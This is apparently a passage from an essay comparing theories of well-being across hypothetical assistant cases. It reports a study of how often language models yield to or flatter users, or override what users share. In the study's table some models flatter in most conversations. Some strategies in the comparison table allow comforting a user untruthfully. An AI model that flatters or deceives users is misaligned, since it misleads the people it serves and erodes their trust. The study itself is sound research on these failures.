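Most of the other strategies favor helping her. The job serves her considered goals, so a capability theorist would support it, and she has already done more reflection than an assistant could reasonably ask of her. An adviser who promotes shared goods would talk about how to protect her friendships and health. One concerned with harm would watch for burnout. An adviser who wants to keep her options open would suggest that she ask for unpaid leave before she resigns.

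Respect for Miriam's choice is enough reason to help with the letter. If she asks whether she will be happier, the assistant can't honestly say yes.

### Verdicts compared

The table shows whether the user would be better off getting exactly what they asked for according to each theory, and what the assistant should do according to each strategy.

| View | Ellen: reassurance | Nadia: praise | Sam: essay | Leo: no ambition | Miriam: vocation |
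|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonism | Yes, if it comforts her | Yes, unless disappointment follows | Yes, if he never needs the subject | Yes, if his contentment lasts | No |
| Actual desires | Yes, if she wants only the words | Mixed | Mostly yes | Yes | Yes |
| Informed desires | Unclear | Yes, until she submits the book | Depends why he enrolled | Unclear | Yes |
| Objective list | No | No | No | Mostly no | Mostly yes |
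| *Expected value* | Comfort her honestly | Praise now, criticize later | Tutor him | No stable answer | Help, narrowly |
| *Shared goods* | Help her reach Paul | Little guidance | Tutor him, weakly | Help; protect friends and health | Help; protect friends and health |
| *Capabilities* | Take down her letter | Help her learn to revise | Tutor him | Check he has a real choice, then help | Help |
| *Options open* | Leave time to apologize | Criticize before she submits | Tutor him | Suggest postponing | Suggest unpaid leave |
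| *Preventing harm* | Comfort her, truthfully or not | Praise | Warn about penalties | Check for depression, then help | Watch for burnout, then help |
| *Reflection* | Ask what she wants to hear | Praise now, ask again later | Ask what he wants from the course | Ask once, then help | Help |

For Ellen, Nadia and Sam, most of the strategies agree because the assistant can offer something the user didn't ask for. The theories disagree about whether to lie to Ellen, but supporters of each could accept honest comfort and a letter to Paul. They could also accept giving Nadia true praise followed by criticism. Tutoring Sam is a weaker compromise, because a hedonist might reasonably prefer that he had his evening off.

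Leo and Miriam each face a choice that a compromise can only delay. Most of the strategies favor helping both of them, but this agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because deference and the capability approach both give great weight to what people choose for themselves and so are not independent. A hedonist who thinks Miriam is making a mistake could fairly complain that only the expected value strategy gives hedonism serious weight.

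### When honesty or respect decides

A conflict is about well-being only if agreeing on a theory of well-being would resolve it. If everyone knew that hedonism was true, a false story might be best for Ellen, but someone could still object to lying to her. Even if everyone accepted an objective list on which Leo would be better off as an engineer, the decision would still be his. Sam's university would object to his deception even if writing the essay himself would never have benefited him.

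Some arguments for honesty rely on a theory of well-being. For example, the argument that an assistant shouldn't lie to Ellen because knowledge is good for her assumes an objective-list theory. Askell and colleagues argue instead that Claude talks to so many people that a lie that seems kind in one conversation can damage trust in all the others. Even a hedonist can accept this, because reassurance from an assistant known to lie to dying people would not comfort them. Anyone who makes this argument should admit that honesty may give Ellen less comfort than a lie would.

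Respect covers decisions about a person's own life, so it protects Leo's and Miriam's decisions but not Sam's deception. It also would not require an assistant to help Ellen disinherit Paul over money he had repaid.

### How current models respond

Pulipaka and colleagues tested honesty and respect without a theory of well-being. In each of their 500 scenarios, one language model played a user who sent five messages and sometimes insisted, cited personal experience or gently pushed back. Another model judged whether the assistant yielded or flattered, and separately whether it ignored, distorted or overrode what the user had shared. They tested eight models with ordinary instructions and with instructions to put accuracy first. They also tested four of the models with instructions to be honest and warm. The table shows how often two of those four failed.

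| Model and instructions | Yielded or flattered | Ignored, distorted or overrode |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, ordinary | 27.4% | 0.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra, accuracy first | 3.1% | 15.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra, honest and warm | 8.2% | 0.9% or less |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, ordinary | 64.4% | 5.5% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, accuracy first | 7.4% | 41.8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, honest and warm | 24.9% | 0.9% |

Requests like Ellen's are probably among the hardest for these models, because both kinds of failure were most common in conversations about family and friends. Of the cases of yielding or flattery that the judge cited, 94% came after the assistant's first reply. An assistant that answered Ellen well at first might therefore still give in when she asked again, and a test of single replies would not detect this.

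Telling a model to put accuracy first would make it less likely to lie to Ellen but more likely to ignore her grief. Training a model to be warm can have the opposite effect. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) found that warmth training raised the rate of wrong answers by an extra 3.4 percentage points when users stated their own beliefs in their messages.

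Instructions to be both honest and warm avoided most of this trade-off, but Pulipaka and colleagues wrote them to do well on the judge's scoring rules. The instructions might work less well with real users, or over a relationship that lasts months.
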